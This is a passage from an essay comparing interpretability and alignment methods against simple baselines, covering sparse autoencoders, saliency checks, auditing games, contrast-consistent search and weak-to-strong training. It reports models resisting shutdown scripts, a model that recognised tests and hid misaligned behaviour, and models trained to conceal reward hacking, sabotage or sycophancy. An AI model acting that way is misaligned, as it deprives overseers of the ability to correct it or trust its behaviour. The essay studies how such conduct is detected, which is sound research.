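The slope of this curve is A/cosh²(Bz). When z is near zero, the slope is close to A, as with an ordinary penalty of strength A, so training still pushes weak coefficients to zero. When z is large, the slope is close to zero, so strong coefficients keep their size.

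The new SAEs gave a better trade-off between using few latents and preserving the model's predictions, often by a wide margin. But when the researchers examined the latents, they found them much harder to interpret. They traced this to latents that were active far too often, some on more than 10% of the data. Changing the settings didn't help, and they stopped pursuing the idea.

The essay doesn't cover what happened next. In the August issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team compared six kinds of SAE. By then it had built numerical tests of interpretability. In one, Claude had to predict which of two texts would activate a latent. The problem with the tanh penalty had disappeared. The team's best guess was that other changes to its training method had fixed it, but nobody had tested which ones. By January 2025, the team's own recipe for training SAEs included a tanh penalty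 (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, 2025).

The team reached the right conclusion about its February SAEs by inspecting them, and trusting the numbers would have been a mistake. Inspection was less reliable for judging whether the penalty was a good idea. The later tests also fit Olah and Jermyn's expectation that metrics would develop from inspection.

The inspection itself compared two methods. The researchers looked at latents trained with two different penalties and preferred one set without needing a metric they trusted. Someone who distrusts summary scores can still read a steered answer next to one from a prompting baseline. An immature field and misleading metrics are therefore reasons to compare methods by inspection, but they don't justify skipping the comparison.

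### Structure from another source

The signal of structure depends on ruling out other sources for the pattern, and Olah and Jermyn mention saliency maps as a case where this fails. These are heat maps showing which parts of an image mattered most to a network's decision. Some look strikingly structured, but much of the structure comes from the original photograph.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps explain what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map at each stage. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it memorised its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal in both tests. Two of the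 methods passed, but two others, guided backpropagation and a variant of it, produced nearly the same map however many layers the researchers randomised.

Some methods fell in between, including one called integrated gradients. A viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after the researchers had randomised many layers, but a correlation that took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the decision fell to zero almost as soon as they started randomising. Here a score exposed a fault that inspection had missed, the reverse of what happened in the tanh case.

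As a control, the researchers also ran an edge detector, which uses no network and no training data. Its output looked very similar to the maps from the methods that failed. The edge detector is also close to a simple baseline, since anyone who only wanted a plausible outline of the important object could have used it instead.

These tests also have limits. *Zoom In* and the SAE papers don't rely on saliency maps, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the images used. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified version of the test it had failed. A photograph of a single bird is a poor test because the bird is the obvious thing to highlight, whatever the network has learned.

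### Autoencoders on random models

SAEs raise the same worry, because text has plenty of structure before any model processes it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) tested this by shuffling the weights of its one-layer model and training an SAE on the result. Many of the SAE's latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure than the text alone could supply. The signal-of-structure argument requires this control, and a team that believed in case studies ran it in its first major SAE paper.

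In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They scored the latents by how well a language model could describe them. In the smallest model, latents from the random version scored relatively low, in line with the 2023 result. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

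The latents still differed. In the trained models, latents from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for abstract ideas, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may well capture more from a trained model and that the average score doesn't show this. Their result supports Olah and Jermyn's suspicion of summary numbers. It also weakens the case for relying on isolated examples, because a latent with a clear, accurate description can come from a network that has learned nothing.

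Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features and trained four types of SAE to recover them. In the more realistic setting, the SAEs accounted for 71% of the variance in the data, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the features. In SAEs with partly frozen random values, trained on a real model, they also found latents for ideas such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which would look like discoveries if presented in a paper.

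Large dictionaries make it more likely that cherry-picked examples are due to chance. If one latent in a thousand matched a nameable concept by luck, a dictionary of 73,728 latents would contain about 74 of them, enough examples for several papers. Hooke's cells are good evidence even if cherry-picked, because searching through noise would never turn up anything like them. That is much less obvious for a latent whose ten most strongly activating texts all mention deadlines.

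The best case studies also show what a latent does. Bricken and colleagues point out that SAE training doesn't use the model's output, so if raising a latent for Arabic script makes the model write Arabic, this is fresh evidence that the model uses that direction. This is a good argument for case studies, but SAEs with partly random directions can also pass some tests of this kind. Korznikov and colleagues tried to edit single facts, for instance to make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. SAEs whose directions could turn at most 37 degrees from their random starting points scored 0.73, against 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. SAEs with completely fixed random directions scored lower, between 0.57 and 0.62.

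*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the criticism to most of the field's methods. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested so many small regions that some were bound to match by chance. The paper collects similar results for saliency maps, SAEs and circuits, all of which can yield plausible explanations of random networks. The problem also affects simple methods. In a small demonstration, a probe on an untrained language model detected the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The paper proposes testing every explanation against deliberately meaningless versions of the network.

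A method could pass all of these checks and still be the wrong tool. The signal of structure, when it holds, is evidence that a phenomenon exists, such as a model representing the Golden Gate Bridge along one direction, but not that using this direction works better than a sentence in the prompt.

### The case for benchmarks

One of the researchers behind AxBench, the 2025 comparison in which prompting came first, replied to Olah and Jermyn in 2026. He has some sympathy for their view because he started out in theoretical linguistics, which still works without fixed benchmarks. But he worries that the lack of benchmarks makes it harder for new ideas to gain recognition. An unknown researcher with an odd idea can get noticed by doing well on a benchmark. Without one, fashion has more influence, and attention goes to groups that are already prominent.

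He concedes that, as Olah and Jermyn fear, benchmarks can lead people to refine old ideas when they should be trying bold new ones. But he thinks a field can have both benchmarks and bold ideas. His team built AxBench in a few months on very little money, so a large laboratory could produce a new benchmark whenever the old one became restrictive.

This reply is partly self-interested, since he helped to create the benchmark he is defending, and it doesn't address the problem of bad metrics. A contest scored on how easily a language model can describe latents would have rewarded some SAEs trained on random networks. His argument is more persuasive about the harm of having no contest. Olah and Jermyn ask how a careful team can avoid fooling itself, and inspecting the data is a sensible answer. But outsiders deciding which of several methods to work on need comparable results, which a selection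 of each method's best examples doesn't provide.

### Omissions the standard doesn't explain

The early SAE papers contain many measurements, so researchers did not simply prefer examples to numbers. Bricken and colleagues said that they had searched for some time for a satisfactory measure of success without finding one, and that they trusted no metric more than human judgement. They called their four detailed examples cherry-picked, but they also tested how interpretable the other latents were. One author rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. In an automated test, Claude used descriptions of latents to predict which tokens they would make more likely, and was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons.

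Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), were just as careful. They worried that scoring latents partly on the texts that activated them most might inflate their method's results, so they repeated the test on randomly chosen text, which probably put their own latents at a disadvantage. These researchers clearly saw value in comparing methods.

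The explanation also fits the steering papers poorly. Zou and colleagues focused on representations spread across many neurons, in deliberate contrast to research on neurons and circuits. Turner and colleagues began with striking examples, but their wedding experiment had a good numerical measure. Li and colleagues used a standard benchmark from the start. All three papers still left prompting out of some of their tests.

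The standard is most useful for explaining why *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper behind Golden Gate Claude, didn't compare its steering examples with prompting. Olah and Jermyn both co-wrote the paper, which came out two months after their essay and used the kind of evidence the essay defends. A model describing itself as a bridge is too strange to attribute to noise, and a reader who accepts the example as proof that the latent is real has little reason to ask whether a prompt could do the same. But the standard explains only why the comparison seemed unnecessary. It didn't rule one out, since prompted answers would also have been qualitative evidence.

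## Understanding as the aim instead of task performance

Researchers can also defend a missing baseline by saying that their paper aimed at understanding rather than task performance. Unlike the appeal to case studies, which held that one intricate example could establish a result, this defense concerns the kind of result sought, so it applies whether the evidence is one example or a thousand measurements. For example, Bricken and colleagues claimed that people could make sense of their SAE's latents, and a linear probe that classified text more accurately would not have contradicted that claim.

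The argument for omitting simple baselines is that a paper contributes an understanding of how a model works, and understanding is not a score on a task, so a simple method that scores well has no bearing on whether the paper succeeded. The first premise is true of some papers but not others. The second is only partly true, because researchers can test an explanation, including against other explanations.

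### When a finding becomes a method

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind distinguished two kinds of contribution in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*: understanding, which is insight into some phenomenon, and methodology, which is insight into how best to solve a type of problem. The team considers it crucial to compare methodology with baselines. For understanding, it asks researchers to derive non-trivial predictions from their interpretation and check them.

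In one project the team supervised, researchers studied what a language model learns when developers train it to reason at length before answering. They compared the reasoning model's token-by-token predictions with those of the original model, before this training. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The researchers guessed that the original model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the original model wrote the text and the reasoning model only decided when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

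Google DeepMind did not think it very important to compare the researchers' method for spotting differences with other methods, because the contribution was the insight about backtracking. But it did want baselines for the hybrid's performance, which would be hard to interpret without them. So the exemption for projects that aim at understanding is much narrower than the argument above implies.

The team also thinks that most contributions relevant to safety are about methodology, because today's models are far from the future systems it worries about. In one of its own projects, researchers found SAE latents that responded to people and things the model knew facts about. Steering with these latents could make the model invent answers or claim not to know the answer to a simple question. The team considers this result more important as evidence that SAEs can discover unexpected things than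 for what it revealed about invented answers. Someone who just wants to know how language models work could reasonably disagree.

A paper that aims at understanding also makes a claim about methods when it suggests a use for its finding. The claim that a latent represents the Golden Gate Bridge is about a model. If the paper adds that such latents can steer models, it is proposing a method, which invites comparison with prompting. Similarly, if a developer proposes to detect lies using a direction that separates true statements from false ones, the alternatives include asking the model and training a probe on labelled lies. An auditor offered a tool for exposing hidden goals needs to know what ordinary conversation with the model would have exposed.

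*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls interpretability actionable if its insights lead people to take actions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have taken. An insight that helps a developer fix a fault does not meet this definition if the developer would have found and fixed the same fault after an hour of chatting with the model.

The defence therefore works well for the 2023 SAE papers but badly for activation addition, which Turner and colleagues presented from the start as a practical tool. It applies to Templeton and colleagues' steering examples only insofar as they were evidence for what a latent meant.

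### Testing one explanation against another

A simpler explanation can turn out to be better, just as a prompt can outperform a steering vector. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a machine-translation system that may represent gender directly or may use a person's profession as a stand-in. Repeating the analysis doesn't rule out either explanation. Researchers need to test the system on cases unlike the original data, where the two explanations predict different results, to learn which is correct and therefore which intervention would work.

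Prompting can also serve as a baseline when the aim is understanding. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. It did this even when it was told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and comply. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

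The researchers contributed to understanding this behaviour without examining any activations. A team that explained the same behaviour with an SAE would have to show what the SAE added. The researchers' explanation has limits, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified prompt.

Researchers who want a complete account of a network have their own ways to test an explanation. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, describes two in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. One is to replace a model's activations with those the explanation predicts and check whether the model still performs well. The other is to disable everything outside the circuit that supposedly produces a behaviour and check whether the behaviour survives. Gao also compares circuits by size. A well-known 2022 circuit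 for completing a sentence with the right name contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though it trained those models from scratch to be easier to interpret.

These scores need baselines as well, because a weak baseline makes an explanation look better than it is. This was a central point in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers written soon after Anthropic's first major SAE paper. A common method is to replace a component's output with its average and measure how much of the lost performance an explanation restores. That starting point is so low that the small version of GPT-2 is already most of the way from it to GPT-4, so an explanation of GPT-4 could score very well while covering only grammar and common phrases.

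One participant roughly estimated that an explanation had to recover at least 98% of GPT-4's improvement over simple word statistics to do better than GPT-3.5. The best explanation the participants discussed was of one attention head in GPT-2, which discourages the model from copying earlier words. It recovered 77% of the head's effect in a loose version and 30–40% in a more specific one. The defender of the field replied that the important differences between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 might lie in a few crucial places, and that replacing components disturbs a model in ways unrelated to the explanation. Both are plausible objections to the threshold, but explanations still need a sensible baseline.

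### Anthropic's auditing game

Auditing games test understanding more directly. One team trains a model to have a problem, and auditors who haven't been told what it is try to find it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that Samuel Marks and colleagues at the company proposed these games in 2025 to check whether an audit works. Because the researchers know the right answer, nobody has to judge whether an explanation merely sounds convincing.

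The researchers' model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. One hidden objective motivated these habits: reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blinded teams found the objective.

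The result shows that auditors can uncover a concealed goal, but it is weak evidence that they needed interpretability to do it. The auditors had a dataset that included some of the documents used to plant the goal. Google DeepMind praised the work but noted that these documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions "amounted to a fancy semantic search" (a search of text by meaning). Four teams are also too few to rank tools, especially as auditors vary in skill and can't repeat the audit once they know the answer.

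Anthropic later replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. An agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. The win rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and combined their findings. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool and found signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. The developers had used the same game while building the agents, so these rates may be unrepresentative.

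Semantic search is a simple but strong baseline in this game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the successful interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. This may not work in practice, because the harmful data could be extremely rare or there might be no specific data to find.

### Auditing games with a simple baseline

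AuditBench makes the comparison that a single game with four teams could not. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained some versions on conversations that showed the behaviour and others on documents that described it, then trained all of them not to confess to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and set of tools.

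The investigator could always chat with the model. The researchers then added one tool at a time, including several that require no access to activations. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue plain text outside the chat format. In some runs, a helper model wrote varied prompts for these tools.

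| Tools available to the investigator | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and one of the three prompting tools, no helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and prefilling, with helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and user sampling, with helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and text completion, with helper | 58.0% |

SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. Tools that used activations helped on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. They did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training against confession.

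One result from AuditBench shows how misleading an isolated success can be. One hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. On one of the easier models, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose latents pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. Prefilling and text completion with the helper each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. Published without those two results, the SAE's improvement over chat would make a persuasive case study of an SAE giving an auditor the right idea.

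The low scores for SAEs partly reflect the investigator's limitations. One model cheated at programming by hard-coding the answers to known tests, and the SAE revealed latents about the format of competitive programming problems. A better investigator might have used this clue, but this one went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. The prompting tools also did no better than chat until they had a helper, so Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the support around a tool matters as much as the tool.

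An elaborate method did better when Anthropic returned to its original game in 2026. The method, a natural language autoencoder, uses one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Auditors without access to the training data that planted the goal found it 12–15% of the time with these descriptions, and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. Anthropic calls the game a toy model and warns that the descriptions can be wrong. Still, interpretability methods need this kind of evidence, because it compares auditors doing the same job with and without the method.

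Audits also need a check for false alarms, since an auditor who flagged every model would catch every bad one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so this was a much easier test than the 2025 game.

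It is also unclear whether any of these results apply to behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises this doubt and notes that results can vary considerably with how researchers trained the model. It still keeps the basic design, and scores each interpretability tool by how much better an AI agent predicts with it than without it.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* extends this idea by proposing to train AI assistants on tasks they could do well only by learning something important about a network's internals, such as predicting what an intervention will do or finding neurons that switch a given behaviour on or off. If such tasks exist, a task score can measure understanding. But the assistant might understand the network while its users still don't. To address this, the paper proposes making the assistant pass its information through a short list of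 concepts that people can inspect.

### Curiosity and usefulness

Some researchers object that demanding useful results would suppress the most valuable work. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Google DeepMind's post that choosing projects for their expected impact or their payoff within ten years steers people away from important scientific contributions. He thinks such contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and suggested that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

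This is a good argument for letting researchers choose topics with no obvious use, but a weak one for omitting comparisons, because Newton and Darwin both argued at length against rival explanations. Newton attacked the theory that swirling matter carries the planets around, and Darwin repeatedly compared natural selection with the separate creation of each species. They had to show that their theories explained the facts better than the rivals did, even though they didn't have to show that the theories were useful.

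Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic, makes a more practical case for curiosity. According to Google DeepMind, his team picks an interesting question and tries whatever comes to mind until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for validating a result at the end but not very helpful before then. One project began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. After a month or two, the team found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to that character, and only then asked whether holding the model to that direction would make the model harder to manipulate.

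Work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the strengths of this approach. The model had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team steered it towards thinking it was in real use by subtracting a direction for awareness of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Steering with several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't bring back the misaligned behaviour, so a team that had only optimised for fewer mentions could have stopped too early.

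But the same project also supports using simple baselines. The best vector came from the difference between a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. Researchers who wait until the end to test a method can still test it against something simple. Google DeepMind also attributes the team's success partly to good judgement and early access to new models, and advises most other researchers to look for an objective test after about two weeks of exploration.

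Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends analysis on longer-term grounds. He compares people who think AI can do without scientific theories to epidemiologists who see no need for genetics, and argues that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques eventually. But he says he still can't point to a success story for interpretability in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, for example, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or an activation to do it. Potts asks the field for more concrete improvements to models alongside its theoretical work.

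Yogesh worries in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that such demands will crowd out the search for understanding. He argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but then have to compete with methods that skip that work. As a result, he fears, projects that only improve people's understanding of models will be dropped in favour of those that improve a metric. This danger is real if every project has to beat a prompt at controlling behaviour, but smaller if the test fits the project's aim. Nanda reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs did well at coming up with unexpected hypotheses, the kind of use that Peng and colleagues also defend.

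One sceptic in the dialogue about mechanistic interpretability wanted researchers to use it for something useful and compare the result with other methods, but was willing to support the field before it became competitive. The sceptic called this support "industrial policy", by analogy with governments that subsidise a promising young industry, and added that the final comparison still mattered. The request for comparisons was public months before Anthropic published its steering examples for Claude 3 Sonnet without showing prompted answers alongside them.

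## Methods meant for cases where the baseline is weak or unavailable

Researchers design some alignment methods for models that don't exist yet. A simple baseline could beat such a method in every test today and still be useless when the method is needed, if it depends on something that will be missing by then. Researchers who make this argument can accept that their method has a practical purpose and that something simpler currently serves it better, without having to say that their paper aims at understanding.

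Most obviously, a baseline may need correct answers that nobody has. If an AI system writes a million lines of code that nobody can check, nobody can label the lines to train a probe. Prompting the model to be honest may not work either, since a deceptive model won't necessarily confess when told to. The people judging the model's work might also have so much less knowledge than the model that they can't judge it without help.

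This argument justifies omitting a baseline only if that baseline needs whatever is missing. A shortage of labels, for example, is no reason to leave out a prompting baseline. The argument also assumes that the new method works without whatever is missing, which researchers have to show.

### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known example is contrast-consistent search (CCS), a label-free method that Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 to recover what a model represents as true, even if its training had taught it to output something else. For instance, a model trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards lying, might learn to lie while its activations still separated truth from falsehood, so asking it questions would be pointless.

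The method starts with yes-no questions and no answers. The researchers write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activations for both versions. One version must be true and the other false. They then subtract the average activation of the "Yes" group from every member of that group, and do the same for the "No" group, which removes most of the difference due to the words themselves. A probe turns each activation into a probability that the statement is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

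(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and the contradictory pair 0.9 and 0.9 gives 1.45.

The formula doesn't determine which end of the resulting direction means "true". Burns and colleagues measured accuracy using whichever assignment scored higher, though they also described a way to choose without labels. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky et al. (2023) later used the logic of "and" statements to make the method fully unsupervised.

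For this purpose, the right baseline is asking the model, and Burns and colleagues tested it under conditions meant to make it fail. They put wrongly answered questions before each new one, hoping that the model would imitate the mistakes. On one model, UnifiedQA, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% for asking but rose slightly for CCS, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models. Correctly answered questions also affected UnifiedQA similarly, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. Still, this was the right kind of test, because it showed the baseline getting worse under conditions that did not hurt the new method.

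### Simpler methods on the same pairs

CCS combines the pairs of contrasting statements with the formula. One can test how much the formula contributed by keeping the pairs and replacing the formula with an older method, as Burns and colleagues did. They applied PCA to the differences between the two activations in each pair. They also searched for a direction along which the differences fell into two clusters.

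| Method | Average accuracy | Uses labels to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, with balanced answers | 67.2% | No |
| PCA on the pairs | 70.1% | No |
| Search for two clusters in the pairs | 70.2% | No |
| CCS | 71.2% | No |
| Supervised probe | 83.7% | Yes |

PCA alone accounted for 2.9 points of CCS's 4.0-point lead over asking the model, so the formula added about one point. Burns and colleagues offered this as evidence that truth is easy to find in a model's activations, not as a challenge to their method. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out in May 2023 that PCA was roughly 97–98% as effective as CCS (slightly more, by the figures in the table). The original paper therefore included the simple baseline, but it was only interpreted as a baseline later.

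There is a mathematical reason for the near tie. Let a and b be the scores that a direction gives to the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question, after subtracting the averages. PCA on the differences looks for the direction that maximises

Var(a − b) = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab]

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, as they would be for confident answers. The last term increases the total when a and b have opposite signs, as they would for consistent answers. PCA therefore favors much the same properties as the CCS formula, although nobody designed it to find truth. Schouten and Bloem (2025) have since rewritten CCS as an eigenproblem, the type of calculation that PCA uses. Their version has an exact solution and performs about as well as the original.

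Farquhar and colleagues found a more serious problem, which affects both PCA and CCS. A probe can get a perfect score from the CCS formula by detecting any yes-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal. It only has to give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent. Training might still tend to produce probes that track truth, so the researchers tested whether it did. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Every label-free method then dropped to chance (50% accuracy) at telling positive reviews from negative ones, while PCA and many of the CCS probes were very good at detecting which word had been added.

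A more realistic version of the experiment replaced the random word with the opinion of a character, Alice. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion of the film instead of the reviewer's. In another test, Alice gave no opinion about the case in question, but she misclassified companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes reproduced her errors, while PCA mostly predicted the correct topic. A supervised probe worked well in all these experiments.

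CCS doesn't fit the usual pattern of a simple method turning out to be better. PCA nearly tied with it on ordinary questions, and both failed when something more prominent than truth was present. The supervised probe succeeded, but it needed answers that would be missing in the intended setting. CCS's failure undermines the claim that it would work where a supervised probe couldn't, which was the reason for wanting it.

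The original experiments had also relied on labels in a less obvious way. Burns and colleagues tested CCS on datasets in which each answer was correct about half the time, and balancing a dataset this way requires knowing the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) showed that CCS can fail when the dataset is imbalanced. Fabien Roger had warned in March 2023, in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, that people were too excited about the results.

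### Label-free methods in 2025 and 2026

The best-known successor to CCS, internal coherence maximization (ICM), works on labels instead of activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). ICM searches for a set of labels with a high score, which depends on how well the model can predict each label from all the others, minus a penalty for contradictions. The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples and adds or revises one label at a time, keeping the changes that improve the score and occasionally one that doesn't. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

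Wen and colleagues compared ICM with a carefully optimised prompt, commercial chat models, and training on human or correct labels. ICM did as well as training on correct labels at spotting common misconceptions and mistakes in school maths. The researchers also found a good stand-in for a task beyond human ability, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. They could score the guesses because the dataset recorded each blogger's gender. Human annotators were right 60% of the time and ICM 80%, about the same as training on correct labels.

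The optimised prompt was often no better than guessing on models without instruction training, so prompting looked like a weak rival. But in January 2026, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) tested simpler label-free methods. In one, the model labels some examples, which then go into the prompt for the next round of labelling. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that this produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. The method needs no more information than ICM does, so the setting ICM is meant for gives no reason to omit it as a baseline. Neither method fully replaces correct labels, however. When the training set grew from 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels improved more than the label-free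 methods did.

Canavan and colleagues then tested CCS, PCA, prompting and other methods on data that more closely resembled the intended setting. Adding a note to maths problems that said a character agreed with one of the two solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their correctness. None of the methods was reliable on all the tests.

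A very simple method gave one of the better results on a task that required ranking safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. Either 99% or all of the training examples were safe. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no method that used those examples scored above 0.75. The simple method, a probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, scored 0.87 on the bigger of two models but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

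Researchers who lack labels for hard cases can still train a supervised probe on easy ones, which anyone can label, and use it on the hard cases if it generalises. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) had already reported that probes could generalise from easy questions to hard ones, and from contexts where a model answered truthfully to contexts where it didn't. A paper on a label-free method should therefore include a probe trained on easy examples, even if it can leave out one trained on hard examples.

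Canavan and colleagues also warn that a label-free method could fail silently. Without knowing the right answers, nobody will notice that the method has found Alice's opinion instead. Comparisons made beforehand therefore matter more when a method is harder to check in use.

### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how people might train a model more capable than themselves. Collin Burns had by then joined OpenAI, and the team had a small model play the part of the humans. They fine-tuned it on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. Their main measure was the share of the gap that the large model, or student, recovered:

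share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the small supervisor scored 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling was 80%, the student would have recovered half of the gap.

A new method needs to beat plain fine-tuning on the flawed labels, because that is what a developer would do by default with the data available. Fine-tuning on correct labels gives an upper bound. When the smallest model supervised the largest on language tasks, plain fine-tuning recovered about 25% of the gap between the smallest model's performance and that upper bound. Adding a training term that reinforced the larger model's confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, plain fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10%.

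The student's accuracy often peaked partway through training and then fell as the student learned to copy its supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the peak would have increased the share recovered on language tasks by 15 percentage points. But finding the peak requires correct answers, which are assumed to be unavailable, so the researchers did not count this as a valid method.

They also tested prompting, with five worked examples labelled by the small model. Prompting did poorly on small students but matched or beat plain fine-tuning on the largest ones, although fine-tuning with the confidence term generally did better still. The team suspected that this result overstated what prompting could do in future, because questions like the test questions had probably appeared in the model's training text, whereas no text contains worked examples of superhuman answers. The same argument could be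 used to justify leaving prompting out, but they reported the result with this caveat.

### Debate and the judge who answers alone

Debate is a proposed way to supervise a model that knows more than its judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors, and the judge decides who is right. Experimenters have usually compared it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) points out, chatbot users deciding whether to accept an answer are already in the judge's position, so consultancy is a realistic alternative to debate. But the experimenters made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, to imitate a worst case in which human feedback can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A judge who always trusted such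 a consultant would be right only half the time.

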